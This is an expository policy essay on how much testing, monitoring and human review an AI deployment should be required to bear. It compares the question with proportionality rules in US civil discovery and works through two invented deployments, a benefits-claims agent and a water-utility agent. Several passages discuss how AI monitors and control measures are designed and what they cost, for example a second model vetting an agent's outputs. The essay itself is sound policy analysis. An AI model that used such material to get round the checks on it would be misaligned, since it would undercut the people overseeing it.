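# How much oversight an AI deployment should be required to bear

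## Oversight effort, its burden, and three example deployments

Organisations that use artificial intelligence usually check on it by testing a system before they use it, monitoring it while it runs, and having a person review some decisions before they take effect. These checks take money and time, and for years firms decided for themselves how much checking to do. Legislators, above all in the European Union, have begun to require some of it. Public policy therefore has to address who should be required to oversee AI systems, how much they should have to spend on it, and what rule should determine the amount.

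No single amount of oversight suits every case. A firm that uses software to summarise meetings risks little more than a garbled action point. A benefits office that lets software decide claims will get some of them wrong every week. A water utility that lets software adjust its controls may run for decades without an accident and then contaminate a city's supply. The same AI model could be used in all three, so we should examine the deployment, meaning one AI system put to one use by one organisation, with given permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly analyses a model together with the software around it, the environment it acts on and the party that gave it authority.

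An AI deployment usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds and supplies the system and a deployer that puts it to use. Oversight effort is the money and time that they or anyone else spend on testing, monitoring and human review of the deployment, plus the resulting delay.

### Testing, monitoring and human review

Testing means checking a system before its first use or before a material change to it. The benefits office might run the software on several thousand old claims whose right answers it already knows. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour while it is in use. People can do this, or software can, such as an alarm that sounds when refusals double in a week. Human review means that a person examines an output or an action and can change or stop it, so a clerk who sees every decision but cannot alter any is only monitoring.

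Researchers often divide oversight differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats detecting failures and intervening in them as parts of one job, usually done by experts in the relevant field or people specially trained to spot AI errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work by who does it, using hiring software as the example. A hiring manager decides whether to rely on the system for each applicant. A technician watches whether its scores across all applicants have drifted out of bounds, and compliance officers look into reports of unfairness. In the terms used here, the manager does human review, while the technician and the compliance officers monitor. The division matters for a budget because the manager's hours grow with the number of applicants, while the technician's mostly do not.

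### What oversight costs, and who pays

Testing requires computing time and people to design the tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gathers public figures on the cost of testing AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. One research project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, which covered each combination of nine models and nine sets of tasks once. Running everything eight times, to learn whether agents succeed reliably, would cost about $320,000. On one set of service tasks, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the test requires consistent success over eight. These figures come from comparing many general-purpose systems, and a benefits office testing one system on its own old claims would need far fewer runs.

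The cost of monitoring depends heavily on design. Lior Gavish of the software company Monte Carlo, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, says that many organisations use a second AI model to vet the first one's outputs, and that this can cost more than running the agent itself. Monte Carlo sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so the claim calls for some caution. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, describes a cheaper arrangement in which lists of pre-approved commands and sealed-off environments cover many of its agents' actions, and only a small share reach the model that decides whether to allow or block them.

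Human review takes staff time, often that of expensive staff. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), which covers software engineering, defines the oversight burden as the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating AI output. It cites practitioners who reported that this work sometimes took more time than the AI had saved. Better evidence than such reports is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers consider reviewing outputs central to overseeing any AI system, but most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have barely begun to study how people oversee AI at work.

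Some of the burden of oversight, such as delay, is never invoiced. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who estimate the effects of new laws, classes needless waiting under "hassle costs" and notes that most assessments omit this category because it is poorly defined. Outside testing can also require companies to disclose secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the most advanced AI companies see model internals, training processes and governance records, but accepts that much of this is legitimately confidential. Its remedies include letting a few auditors read the material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

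Oversight can also prevent benefits. Organisations buy agents so that people need not attend to each step, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that close oversight can undo that advantage. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a small company may never launch its product if it faces an audit it cannot afford. Potential customers then lose the benefits of that product without knowing it.

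Providers pay for most of the testing that the public can see. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and finds that developers ran 68% of them in-house. Outside evaluators are funded mostly by philanthropy and by fees from AI companies, which gives them a reason to please the companies they assess. Governments pay for some of the rest. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million. Deployers generally pay their own reviewers, and both providers and deployers can pass costs on in their prices. The people whom oversight protects may be neither customers nor owners of these firms. The European Commission observes that the costs of regulation tend to fall on an identifiable group, while the benefits are spread across society and arrive later.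 The same pattern in oversight gives the party that pays for it a reason to buy too little.

### What the law adds to ordinary care

A careful water utility would test its control software even if no statute mentioned AI. The cost of a legal duty is therefore only what the duty adds to business as usual. *Annex 4*, an older Commission guide to measuring paperwork, identifies the added activities as those that businesses would stop if the legal requirement were removed. Benefits have to be counted the same way. If the utility would have caught a fault anyway, catching it is not a benefit of a rule that requires the utility to look for it.

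Legal duties to oversee AI are still fairly limited. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal class based mainly on a system's purpose, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers must assign competent staff, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the Act as not requiring deployers to implement the oversight measures that the provider specifies. A court might interpret the duty to follow instructions more broadly, but none will have the chance for a while because the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

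Part of the legal burden comes from missing guidance and documentation requirements, which have little to do with checking AI systems. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that missing standards and guidance made compliance more burdensome than businesses and public authorities had expected. When the Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized firms, it estimated savings of at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). A regulator could cut some of this spending without reducing how closely anyone monitors an AI system.

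Much oversight is already voluntary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing of the leading models depends on their makers choosing to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a rough measure for agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of an outside tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the safeguards may not work. Even so, the figures suggest that a law requiring some safeguard on every agent would change less than a reader of the law might expect.

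### Stakes, autonomy, reversibility and expected loss

How much oversight a deployment should bear depends on its stakes, meaning the size and kind of harm it could cause, including harm to outsiders. Zhu and Cai stress that people can suffer the consequences of an agent's actions without having operated it or given it any authority.

Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions. Zhu and Cai use the word more narrowly, for sustained control in which a system selects and revises its own actions under delegated authority. They also separate what a model can do from what it has permission to do. This distinction is useful well beyond their definition, since a weak model may have broad permissions and a highly capable one may have none. Their scale of authority runs from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. A deployer can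 often move a system along that scale by editing its permissions, without changing the model.

Reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo a harm, how fully, at what cost and how quickly. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and the example given is an email to a customer. This low figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't measure severity, so that email counts the same as a poisoned reservoir. Software engineers often rely on rollback, which returns a system to an earlier safe state, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this may be impossible once an agent has taken a consequential action in the world.

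Expected loss combines probability and size. Multiply the probability of each possible harm by its size, then add up the results:

expected loss = (probability of harm 1 × size of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × size of harm 2) + …

A tail risk is a harm that is too rare to appear often in records but may still dominate this sum because it is so large.

A proportionality test is any rule that limits a required effort by comparing its burden with its expected benefit. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American federal courts apply one to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. For AI oversight, the benefit is mainly the reduction in expected loss. Monitoring that halves an expected loss of $200,000 a month is worth up to $100,000 a month, and a regulator bound by such a test could not require a programme that costs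 twice that. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system to enable its human overseers to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't define the phrase with a figure.

### Three invented deployments

The three deployments in the table and their numbers are invented. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they describe each system before anyone adds further oversight.

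| | Notes tool | Claims agent | Water agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarises meetings | Decides benefit claims | Takes control actions at a water utility |
| Monthly volume | Any | 100,000 decisions | 10,000 actions |
| Chance of harm each time | Unspecified | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Size of the harm | Trivial | $200 on average | $2 billion |
| Expected loss per month | Close to zero | $200,000 | $200,000 |
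| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by correcting the notes | Yes, on appeal | Largely not |

The notes tool is there as a reminder that for some deployments the right amount of required oversight may be next to nothing. The other two have the same expected loss:

- claims agent: 100,000 × 1/100 × $200 = $200,000 a month
- water agent: 10,000 × 1/100,000,000 × $2,000,000,000 = $200,000 a month

The claims agent and the water agent would have very different monthly losses. The claims agent makes about 1,000 wrong decisions a month. If the errors are independent and each costs the average amount, the loss will fall between roughly $188,000 and $212,000 in 95 months out of 100. The water agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in any month. At this rate, it has an almost 99% chance of going ten years without a loss, and a disaster comes about once in 830 years.

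Suppose a regulator lets required oversight cost each organisation as much as its whole expected loss, which is the most that even perfect oversight could be worth on this measure. At $40 an hour, $200,000 buys 5,000 hours of staff time a month. The benefits office could employ about thirty full-time clerks, who would have a thousand errors to look for and would know within weeks whether they were finding them. The utility could keep about seven engineers on duty at all times, but an engineer who worked there for forty years would have roughly a 95% chance of never seeing the event they were hired to watch for.

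Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare large harm with a frequent small one, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They define risk as the full list of possible outcomes, with the likelihood and severity of each. From that list they draw a curve showing the probability of losing more than any given amount. For the claims agent, the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a month is practically 100% and the chance of losing more than $1 million is practically zero. For the water agent, both chances are 1 in 10,000.

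This argument is about how to describe risks, and it does not by itself show that the water agent should bear more oversight. Someone can accept that the curves differ and still hold that a dollar of expected loss counts the same wherever it falls. A rule based only on expected loss therefore gives the claims agent and the water agent the same oversight budget if oversight would remove the same share of the loss in each case. Those who think that proportionality tests underweight tail risks would say that the water agent's budget is too small.

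## How courts limit the cost of discovery

American federal judges consider more than cost and expected loss when they apply the proportionality test to discovery. They need some such test because the party that asks for evidence rarely pays to find it, and so may request evidence that costs far more to find than it is worth. A dismissed employee's lawyer can spend an hour drafting a request for every email about staffing, and the company may then spend months searching. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1978 that the responding party is presumed to bear this expense.

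The responding side can misbehave too. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, point out that when a request is vague, the responding party's lawyers have to decide which documents fit it. This work helps their opponent, so they have an incentive to do it badly. The requester then receives fewer relevant documents and has to sift through more irrelevant ones.

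### Rule 26 and its six factors

The advisory committee that drafts the federal rules added a proportionality test to Rule 26 in 1983. It wanted to stop parties from using discovery "to wage a war of attrition", but it noted that cases about free speech or employment practices can matter far beyond the money involved. Judges made little use of the test. The committee suspected that they were overlooking it, so it moved the wording in 1993 and added a cross-reference in 2000. Neither change had much effect.

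In December 2015 an amendment put the test into Rule 26(b)(1), which defines the scope of discovery. Evidence now has to be both relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case" before a party is entitled to it. The rule lists six factors:

1. The importance of the issues at stake. A plaintiff who wants a court to stop the government from suppressing speech may ask for no money at all, and the government should still have to spend something on producing evidence. How much is a value judgment. The committee moved this factor to the top of the list in 2015 so that nobody would take money to be the main concern.
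2. The amount in controversy. This is usually the easiest factor to measure when the plaintiff wants only damages.
3. The parties' relative access to relevant information. An employee may have a few letters while the employer has the whole personnel database. The committee accepted that the heavier burden then falls on the party with more information, "and properly so".
4. The parties' resources. These can be hard to pin down. A company may have little cash and a rich parent, and a poor plaintiff may have a wealthy lawyer who is working for a share of the winnings. The committee added that wealth does not justify unlimited requests and that poverty does not rule requests out.
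5. The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues. The judge has to forecast how documents that nobody has yet produced would affect the outcome. Requesters tend to exaggerate their importance and responders to play it down.
6. Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. The judge uses the first five factors to decide this one.

Gelbach and Kobayashi give an example of the sixth factor. A plaintiff sues for $100,000 and has an even chance of winning. A wide search of the defendant's files would raise that chance to 75% and cost the defendant $30,000. The extra 25 percentage points are worth $25,000 to the plaintiff, $5,000 less than the search costs. A judge who looked only at these figures could refuse the search or make the plaintiff pay for it, in which case a plaintiff interested only in money would drop the request.

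Proportionality "cannot be reduced to a simple quantitative formula", according to the *Commentary on Proportionality in Electronic Discovery* (2017), which The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, produced with lawyers and judges. A fixed ratio of burden to benefit could also be unjust. Suppose a plaintiff is certain to win $1 million, but only if the defendant spends $2 million on discovery. A judge who never let discovery cost more than the amount in dispute would save the defendant more than the plaintiff lost, but would defeat a valid claim.

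For benefits that have no price, Gelbach and Kobayashi mention the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "breakeven analysis", in which the judge works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost and then considers whether it is plausibly that large. In the $100,000 case, the evidence would have to be worth only another $5,000 to people outside the lawsuit, though judges will still disagree about whether it is.

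Under the committee's 2015 note, the parties and the court share a "collective responsibility" to consider proportionality. A party cannot refuse a request with a boilerplate objection that it is disproportionate. Anyone who calls evidence important should be able to explain how it bears on the issues. The committee recognised that requesters may know little about the burden of responding, so the responder will have to provide most of the details of cost. Gelbach and Kobayashi would also have the responder explain why documents don't matter when the requester believes they do but doesn't know how much. Before the amendment, the law professor Stephen Burbank had warned that requesters would in practice bear the burden of establishing proportionality.

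### Utah's fixed caps

Utah's courts adopted a more mechanical system in November 2011. The committee behind it thought that the federal rules suited large, complex cases and that many people could no longer afford to sue in the state's courts. The new rule requires the requester to show that discovery is both relevant and proportional. It also sorts cases into three tiers, each with a standard allowance of discovery. These were the limits in 2015, when the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, evaluated the system:

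| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in dispute | $50,000 or less | Between $50,000 and $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
| Hours for questioning witnesses of fact under oath | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Written questions | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for documents | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests to admit facts | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Days to finish | 120 | 180 | 210 |

Cases that don't seek a stated sum go into Tier 2. Parties can have more discovery if they agree on it or persuade a judge, but they must certify that the additional discovery is proportional and that their clients have approved a budget. The top tier has no upper limit, so a $300 million dispute starts with the same 30 hours as a $300,000 one.

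The evaluators compared about 52,600 cases filed in the first half of 2011 with about 47,500 filed in the first half of 2012. They followed each case until it ended or until June 2014, surveyed lawyers and held discussions with judges. After the change, cases of every type ended sooner. Settlement rates rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in Tier 3 and in lower-tier cases other than debt collection and family cases. Discovery disputes became less common in Tier 3 and in Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, but they doubled in debt collection cases, from 2.6% to 5.2%. Parties filed agreements to exceed the standard discovery allowance in only 0.9% of cases and contested motions to exceed it in 0.4%.

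It is hard to know how much of this the caps caused. Every Utah court changed its rule on the same day, so there were no courts under the old rule to compare with. Around the same time, the state also introduced a faster procedure for discovery disputes, electronic filing and a new staffing system. Settlements rose even in cases where the defendant never filed an answer, which rarely involve discovery. The National Center for State Courts calls this a "shadow effect" of the new rule, but something else could equally have caused the rise. The evaluation also could not show whether litigation became cheaper, because its cost survey had no earlier figures for comparison.

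Some lawyers seem to have worked around the caps. The share of cases in Tier 1 fell, yet the share of judgments below $50,000 rose, which suggests that some plaintiffs inflated their claims to get a larger allowance. Judges suspected that lawyers were agreeing to extra discovery without telling the court. Lawyers also told the evaluators that they had finished fact discovery on time in only 38% of their Tier 1 cases, a quarter of their Tier 2 cases and none of their Tier 3 cases.

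A clerk can apply Utah's caps by reading one number in the complaint, while a federal judge may need briefs and a hearing to weigh six factors. But the plaintiff chooses that number, and it doesn't show who has the evidence or whether that evidence would change the result.

### Sampling, staging and cost shifting

A judge who doubts that a search is worthwhile can order part of it first. In a 2007 case against the federal government, *AAB Joint Venture v. United States*, the court made the government restore a sample of its back-up tapes at its own expense, after which the two sides could argue about whether more tapes were likely to contain relevant evidence and who should pay to restore them. The sample reduced the guesswork in the fifth factor. Sampling works best when the evidence is spread widely. If a decisive email is on only one of a hundred tapes, a random sample of ten tapes has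 a 90% chance of missing it.

Staging discovery means starting with the cheapest and most promising sources and going further only if the case still needs it. The Sedona Conference gives the example of a company that has already collected and reviewed documents for a similar lawsuit or a government investigation. The company can quickly hand over a selection of those documents, and the parties can then see what is missing. Requesters can also narrow their demands once they learn the cost. Moss (2009), in *Litigation Discovery Cannot Be Optimal but Could Be Better*, describes a dispute over employee benefits in which recovering 34,000 claim forms and medical bills might have taken 4,000 hours and $80,000. The plaintiff cut the request to 3,000 claims, and the court allowed the smaller request.

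With cost shifting, the requester pays some or all of the cost of discovery. Since 2015, Rule 26 has expressly allowed judges to shift costs for good cause. In the influential 2003 case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the court reserved cost shifting for data that are relatively hard to access, such as those on backup tapes. The following year, a court in Illinois made the plaintiffs in a harassment suit pay 75% of the $249,000 cost of an email search.

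Cost shifting is attractive because judges learn something from how requesters respond. A party that has to pay $30,000 for evidence will request it only if it believes the evidence is worth that much. But a party that doesn't have $30,000 will also withdraw its request, however good the evidence might be.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems. Other publishers and authors also sued, and the federal court in Manhattan has combined 16 of the lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs wanted logs of ChatGPT conversations, which could show how the system used their work. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports.

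Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. The logs were randomly sampled from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI objected that the logs were irrelevant and that producing them would invade its users' privacy. It offered to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Wang rejected the offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and later refused to reconsider. She considered the logs relevant and thought several safeguards protected the users, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

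District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He also found that Wang had not ignored potentially less burdensome options, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

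The burden in dispute fell on ChatGPT's users, who were not parties to the case. Limiting the sample to 20 million logs, at most about one in 500 of those OpenAI keeps, greatly reduced that burden, and removing names reduced it further. OpenAI's proposal to produce only the conversations that matched a search would have exposed even fewer. But the plaintiffs could not have learned from those how common matches were among all conversations, and they would have had to trust OpenAI's search. The third factor also favoured the plaintiffs, because only OpenAI had the logs.

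Stein considered only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and found that they were neither. Another judge might have accepted OpenAI's search and also been upheld. The test has six factors and no weights, so two reasonable judges can reach opposite results on the same facts.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in addition to the earlier 20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The additional logs dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. A lawyer for several of them said that the company had been "making misrepresentations" for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs, according to ABC News' *News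 outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In the motion, they also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are one side's allegations, but they point to a weakness of proportionality tests, since the party that knows the most about the burden also has the most to gain from misstating it.

### What discovery usually costs

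The typical federal lawsuit is very different from the OpenAI case. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) asked lawyers about particular federal cases that had closed in late 2008. Lee and Willging work for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. About 47% of the lawyers they approached responded. Median spending on discovery, including lawyers' fees, was 1.6% of the stakes for plaintiffs and 3.3% for defendants. The median estimate of the stakes was $160,000 among plaintiffs' lawyers and $200,000 among defendants' lawyers. More than half of the lawyers thought discovery had cost the right amount relative to their client's stakes.

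Moss cites much higher figures from a 1998 study by Willging and other colleagues. In the most expensive 5% of cases, discovery made up 90% of the cost of litigation and came to 32% of the amount in controversy. The two sets of figures are compatible because a median doesn't depend on how expensive the most expensive cases are. Spending also varied widely in the 2009 survey, where the median defendant spent $20,000 on the whole case and the defendant at the 95th percentile spent $300,000.

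These figures are rough and may be out of date. More than half of the lawyers approached in 2009 did not reply, those who did were estimating, and companies have accumulated many more digital records since 2008. Lawyers' general impressions are less consistent than their reports on particular cases. Most of Lee and Willging's respondents disagreed that parties abuse discovery in almost every federal case, but almost half of the respondents to a separate survey of the American College of Trial Lawyers believed that parties do. Most cases would probably stay cheap without any proportionality test, and the test probably matters for a small, very expensive minority. A rule-maker who looked only at the typical case would see little reason for the test.

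### Ruling before the evidence is in

Moss argues that judges cannot apply a proportionality test well even in the cases that need it. To value a piece of evidence, a judge needs three quantities:

- L, the size of the case, which is usually the amount in controversy
- p, the probability that the plaintiff would win at trial
- Δp, the change that the evidence would make to p

In the $100,000 example, L was $100,000, p was 50% and Δp was 25 percentage points. Real judges don't get these numbers. L may be uncertain until trial, because plaintiffs often combine a strong claim for their losses with a weaker one for punitive damages, and some cases concern things with no market price. Δp depends on documents the judge has not seen and on what witnesses will say, which nobody knows before they testify.

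The argument about p is less familiar, since judges almost always say that the merits of a case have no bearing on discovery disputes. Moss thinks that they should. More evidence is unlikely to rescue a hopeless claim, and an overwhelming one soon needs no more. Evidence helps most when the case could go either way. Moss puts this into a simple model in which the court chooses the amount of discovery, Q, to minimise the combined cost of discovery and of wrong verdicts:

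total cost = aQ + (b/Q)(p − p²)

Here a is the cost of a unit of discovery, and b reflects how valuable the evidence is. Dividing by Q means that each extra unit prevents fewer errors than the one before. The term p − p² is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero when the result is certain. The total is lowest when

Q = √(b(p − p²)/a)

Under Moss's formula, a case with a 10% chance deserves 60% as much discovery as one with even odds, and a case with a 1% chance deserves about 20% as much. Moss chose the formula for its general shape, so these figures are illustrations. The conclusion that close cases deserve the most discovery doesn't depend on them.

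Judges learn p from the evidence, but they have to rule on discovery before the parties have gathered it. Moss compares this to the folk song about a hole in a bucket, in which the repair turns out to require the bucket itself. An organisation deciding whether to pay for a test of an AI system faces a similar circular problem.

Plaintiffs cannot show the judge that they have a strong case just by saying so, because those with weak cases will say the same. The judge can see what kind of case it is, such as a discrimination claim or a contract dispute, and has little choice but to give every case of that kind roughly the same discovery, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. Suppose that half the cases have even odds of winning, half have a 10% chance, and the judge cannot tell them apart. In Moss's model, the best single allowance is about 82 units of discovery, which is too few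 for the close cases and too many for the weak ones. Over time this may change which cases people bring, since weak claims get more discovery than they warrant and good ones may not be worth filing.

Moss proposes that a judge who is inclined to refuse an expensive search should order the responding party to preserve the evidence, and should reconsider the request after summary judgment. Existing rules allow this. Either side can ask for summary judgment before trial, and a judge grants it if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. By rough estimates that Moss cites, about a third of federal cases end at this stage or through an earlier motion to dismiss, and the cases that survive are more likely to be close.

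One objection is that a plaintiff whose only proof is in the expensive records may lose at summary judgment without them. Moss answers that the remedy covers only discovery that courts would otherwise have refused, so this plaintiff is no worse off than before. That holds only if judges don't start postponing searches they would have allowed, and Moss recommends a new rule to discourage that. The remedy also works only if the evidence still exists later. The Sedona Conference warns that a mistake about what to preserve can permanently destroy information, whereas parties can usually correct a mistake about what to produce.

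Moss is more optimistic about measuring cost, and considers it feasible in many cases because parties regularly give judges detailed estimates of the hours and dollars involved. Gelbach and Kobayashi doubt this because judges cannot easily observe how hard it is for a company to search its own files, and the company has a reason to overstate the difficulty. Their doubt seems justified when only the company understands the systems that hold the records.

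### Benefits to people outside the case

Even a judge who knew L, p and Δp exactly could get the answer wrong, because those quantities measure only what the evidence is worth to the parties. Gelbach and Kobayashi show how much this can matter by extending their $100,000 example. The defendant is now a construction company deciding whether to spend $40,000 to protect the pavement beside its site. If it doesn't, one passer-by will suffer a $100,000 injury, so society is better off if the company spends the money.

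But the company is overconfident about its chances in court. It puts its chance of losing at 10% without the wide search and 15% with it. It would spend $15,000 on other legal costs either way.

| What the company expects an injury to cost it | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| The search | $0 | $30,000 |
| Other legal costs | $15,000 | $15,000 |
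| Total | $25,000 | $60,000 |

If the company expects judges to refuse the search, it will not spend $40,000 on preventing the injury to avoid a cost of $25,000, and someone gets hurt. If it expects judges to allow the search, it will spend the $40,000 to avoid a cost of $60,000. The search looked wasteful to the judge because it cost $30,000 and was worth only $25,000 to the plaintiff, but a company that expected it would have spent $40,000 to prevent a $100,000 injury.

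Gelbach and Kobayashi call the example "highly contrived", and it relies heavily on the company's overconfidence. Most of the deterrence comes from the $30,000 bill, which works like a fine and would fall just as heavily on a careful company sued by mistake. Larger damages might deter carelessness at less cost. The example is more persuasive as a warning that judges weigh the request after the injury has happened, when the deterrent effect on other companies is easy to overlook.

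Discovery can also benefit people outside the lawsuit. It can give courts a fuller record on which to base precedents, and the risk of an expensive civil rights suit encourages large employers to prevent discrimination before anyone complains. In other lawsuits, the benefit to society is smaller than the benefit to the parties. When creditors fight over the assets of a bankrupt firm, each gains by proving a larger share, but the total stays the same, so the money spent on evidence is mostly wasted. Gelbach and Kobayashi therefore conclude that one cannot tell from theory alone whether there is too much litigation or too little. A judge has to work out which kind of case it is, usually with help only from the two parties, neither of whom represents outsiders.

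## The discovery factors applied to an AI deployment

A regulator deciding how much oversight to require of an AI deployment could use the six factors in Rule 26 almost unchanged. Each factor becomes a question about the deployment. Most of the answers differ between the claims agent and the water agent, even though their expected losses are identical.

| Factor in discovery | Question about a deployment | Claims agent | Water agent |
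|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | What kind of harm could it do? | Lost income, correctable on appeal | Illness and death across a city |
| Amount in controversy | How much could people lose? | About $200,000 in a typical month | $2 billion at once |
| Access to information | Who knows how it behaves? | The provider and the benefits office | The provider and the utility |
| Resources | Who can afford oversight? | A public agency | A utility, perhaps a small one |
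| Importance of the discovery | What would a check reveal? | Errors, within days | Often nothing |
| Burden against benefit | Is the check worth it? | Reviewing every decision is not | Reviewing every action may be |

A dollar total doesn't show who loses the money. A $200 error can leave a family on benefits unable to buy groceries, and if most of the thousand monthly errors hit disabled claimants, the average won't show it. The total also doesn't reflect that contaminated water can kill people. A regulator could follow Rule 26 and consider the kind of harm before the money. This factor doesn't rank the two deployments, but it makes it harder to dismiss either as a $200,000 problem.

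The amount in controversy is what a plaintiff could win, not discounted for the chance of losing. Its closest equivalent for AI is therefore the worst plausible loss. If a faulty update made the claims agent get every decision wrong for a month, at a loss of $200 per decision, the total would be $20 million. The water agent could cause a loss a hundred times as large with one action.

The provider and the deployer know the most about a deployment. The provider knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed. Deployers know the setting: the benefits office has the appeal records, and the utility knows which valves can do damage. A benefits claimant, by contrast, has only a refusal letter. In discovery, the side with more information bears more of the burden of producing it, and the same reasoning suggests that providers and deployers should do most of the testing and disclosure.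 But outsiders should examine deployments too. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and that outside assessors bring independence and a wider range of backgrounds. They also note that AI companies have discouraged such assessors by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose safety flaws.

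How much a check would reveal depends as much on the check as on the deployment, and an uninformative check is not worth requiring even when the stakes are high. A clerk who re-examines 1,000 random decisions by the claims agent should find about ten errors, which may be enough to suggest a pattern. An engineer who watches the water agent for a month will almost certainly see no disaster, whether or not the agent has a dangerous flaw. Feeding the agent false sensor readings in a simulator might reveal more.

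Weighing burden against benefit can give unexpected results. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs five minutes for each decision or action. Reviewing all the claims agent's decisions would cost about $333,000 a month, more than the entire expected loss of $200,000. If half the errors fell in a tenth of the decisions, and software could pick out that tenth, reviewing only those would cost $33,000 and save up to $100,000. The water agent takes a tenth as many actions, so reviewing all of them would also cost $33,000. That would be worthwhile if reviewers caught at least one in six disasters, but it is unclear whether people can do that well at spotting something they have never seen.

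### Whether a small firm should do less

The resources factor is the hardest to transfer. A judge may ask less of a party that has little money. For AI, the equivalent would be letting a ten-person company do less oversight than a multinational that sells the same product.

Suppose both companies sell the water agent, and an oversight programme costing $1 million a year would halve the agent's expected loss of $2.4 million a year. The programme would save $1.2 million a year, more than it costs, so it is worth having whichever company sells the agent. If a regulator excuses the small company because it cannot afford the programme, the people who drink the water bear that $1.2 million in expected losses, which means they subsidise the company without being asked.

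California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets duties for "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, and increases those duties with size. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

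Legislators first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September they had raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee's September analysis presents both changes as responses to the bill's opponents. The final figure seems to reflect negotiation more than any estimate of risk.

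There is a reasonable case for thresholds like these. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $500 million a year and 10% from one that brings in $5 million. Caputo (2025) describes computing thresholds as a way to keep burdens on the big companies best able to bear them. Size may also be a fair proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that frontier systems each cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that only five to ten American firms make them. A regulator with few technical experts can watch ten firms much more closely than a thousand.

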